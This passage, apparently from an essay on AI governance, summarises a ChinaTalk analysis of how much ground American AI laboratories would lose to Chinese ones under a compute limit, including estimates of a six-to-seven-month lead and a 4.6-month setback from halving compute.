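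Whether one country could accept such a limit depends partly on how far the lost compute would set it back. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones. It argues that American laboratories could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than people expect, because each step in ability requires multiplying the compute used for the last one. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, halving it once sets a laboratory back 4.6 months, which is most of the lead. The delay would be longer if running fewer experiments also slowed the improvement of methods. But Chinese laboratories would also have less American progress to learn from. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely, and concludes that the United States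 would probably keep a lead, though a smaller one.
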